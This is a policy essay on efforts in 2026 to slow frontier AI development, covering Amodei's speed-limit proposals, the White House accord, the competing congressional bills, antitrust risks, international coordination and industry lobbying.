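The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made one request, that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research across the industry. The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

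The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", and said that the tools for using that option don't exist. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't propose a law or a speed. They addressed their request to the government and asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, noticed this gap and added that he would like laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily.

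The request was mild enough to be easy to sign, but it may still have been useful. Schulman said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each laboratory would slow down if it expected the others to, then a laboratory has more reason to slow down when it learns that a rival's chief scientist is worried too.

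### Amodei's plan and the fourteen days

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

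Amodei followed this in November with five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding.
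5. The industry would pace the frontier, so that capabilities didn't run ahead of safety and security.

He also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. This goes well beyond the power over deployment that he supported in June. It partly answers the complaint that he would let the public decide only how companies use AI, because the government could also prevent a company from building a model.

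The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors.

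Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

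Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would buy if companies applied them to every new model.

| Measure | Delay before AI research is fully automated | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week postponement causes even less delay, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In Lifland's model the delay is two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they are far below the many years of slower development that he thinks safety requires.

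Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if nothing at all happened during each wait, humanity would gain

6 × 14 = 84 days

In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

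Häggström's principle is that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would deny that he is on such a track, since he thinks a careful company in the lead makes disaster less likely. But he considers 60 days a reasonable legal minimum, so 14 days is inadequate by his own standard, and only the competition can explain the difference.

### The accord of 29 September

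The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees all three.

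The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president spoke warmly of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

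On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan. The deadlines let the public see whether the companies keep their word. But the auditors report to the board of the company that hires them, and nobody outside that company gains the power to stop anything.

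Karpf had predicted trouble with this kind of arrangement in mid-September, before the companies signed the accord. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. Unless the government also compels AI companies, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

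After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Outside auditing can work if someone with legal power inspects the auditors. The accord allows for such oversight, since it mentions that laws may eventually make sense.

### The bills before Congress

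Hashim and colleagues compare the three major bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
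| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on the resources that go into a model. The centre could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

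Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would start after 18 months. Lifland estimates that even the longest waiting period Amodei proposes would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. A developer that wants the law in force before the danger arrives therefore has to argue for an earlier start or wait much longer itself.

Legislators must also decide what to limit. Nobody can yet settle arguments over whether a model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could at least try to measure.

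On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested limiting capabilities directly. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while using reinforcement learning to make its model much better at acting on its own, so the rule might encourage the kind of training that worries people most. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on the idea.

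### When slowing down looks like a cartel

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

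The subscribers have to prove that an agreement exists, and showing that several executives praised the same essay may not be enough. If there is an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price before the US Supreme Court, saying that cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left any exceptions to Congress.

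But companies may lobby together for a law that restricts their own industry. The Supreme Court settled this in 1961 in a case about railways that had jointly campaigned for laws against lorry companies. So antitrust law can explain why laboratories haven't signed a private agreement to slow down, but it doesn't stop them from jointly asking Congress to pass the SAFE AI Act.

### Between countries

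Shortly before the employees asked the US government for an international effort, its delegation to a February 2026 summit in India called for "the rejection of global governance" in favour of each country's sovereignty over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two modest institutions. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and the other is a yearly dialogue between governments, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. When the assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. The panel can give every government the same information, which matters most to countries with no frontier laboratory. But it makes no rules, and its mandate leaves out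 military AI.

American officials have since been more willing to talk to China directly. The planned hotline for reporting AI incidents came out of a Chinese state visit in September. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI might likewise cover only what each side can check from a distance, such as very large data centres.

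China's government says it wants global rules. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in November 2026 its planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make it harder for American companies to say that talks would be pointless, but they don't prove that China would accept inspectors, since a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader.

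### Lobbying while racing

Anthropic's strategy depends on the idea that a leading company gets a hearing in Washington and can use it to argue for strong rules. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might have made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

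Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have decided every question afresh. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves, and the department could never have set standards for them. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thinks the bill had good provisions on security and automated research, but that the company's business interests had won.

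Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was imprecise and the company would revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that it shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. The criticism seems to have worked. But the public learned about the first draft only through a leak, so a company that wants credit for its lobbying should publish the bills it circulates.

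Even good lobbying may not be enough, since a company that warns of disaster while preparing its next model gives legislators a reason to doubt the warning. Some writers therefore want developers to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in November, while Mowshowitz, Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disagreed with him. A company that stopped would give up billions, and few people would still call its warnings marketing. But it could do this only once, and if Congress then did nothing, the company would have lost much of its influence over those that carried on. Whether lobbying is enough for now depends on how likely it is to succeed before the dangerous models arrive, and the 18-month delay in the strongest bill is discouraging.

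### Funding the opposition

Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI and helped write its proposal for limits. He also gave his own money as an early donor to Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and fight state laws it considers harmful. If such a group helps defeat state laws before Congress has passed anything, nobody has the power to say no, even if its donors sincerely want one national law instead of fifty different ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

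A developer that pays to defeat rules can't excuse its racing by saying that no law restrains its competitors, because it is partly responsible for the lack of one. The same would apply to a company that leaves the lobbying to a trade association, so the duty has to include disclosing what the company, its leaders and its lobbyists spend, and on which bills.

### When the regulator is the danger

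Anthropic had some reason to fear a strong regulator. The administration had taken two of its models offline in June, and Hashim thinks the leaked bill was the company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious" government. Officials who can halt any AI project could punish a critic or protect a friend's company. They could also order every private laboratory to stop while the military carried on in secret, which would leave one unaccountable developer instead of several.

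Secrecy makes such abuse easier. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework the government uses to review frontier models. Amodei likewise wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined process, without "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A regulator would be much less dangerous if it had to publish its reasons and apply the same limits to government projects.

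Courts can help too, if a halt can begin before they rule. A company could otherwise release a dangerous model, or use it to build the next one, while judges were still reading the evidence. American judges already issue emergency orders that usually lapse after 14 days unless someone justifies extending them. A halt on AI training could work the same way, taking effect immediately and ending unless the regulator persuaded a court to continue it. If the halt turned out to be a mistake, it would have delayed the company by weeks, but it might be impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model.

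These safeguards are weaker for an international body, because no world court could reliably overrule it. That is a reason to limit it mostly to inspecting data centres and reporting what it finds, and to let governments give any orders. The body would then depend on governments to act, but it couldn't easily become tyrannical.

### Binding only the conscientious

As long as the duty is only moral, developers who take it seriously will slow down and the others will catch up. That is unfair to the careful developers, and it could be worse for everybody if it puts a careless company in the lead. A law would solve this problem by binding all companies equally, including those that think the danger is imaginary.

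Until there is a law, the unfairness gives one developer a complaint against another, but it doesn't weaken the public's claim against either. Much of what the duty requires would also barely slow a developer in a race. Anthropic could publish its draft bills, support a strong one and help design inspections without falling behind OpenAI.

Waiting 60 days is different, because a company that waits alone could lose its lead. But it could publicly promise to wait the full 60 days as soon as its main rivals accept the same terms and inspectors can check compliance. A government agency could collect the promises, which might also reduce the antitrust risk. If the rivals then refused, the public would at least know which companies were preventing a slowdown.
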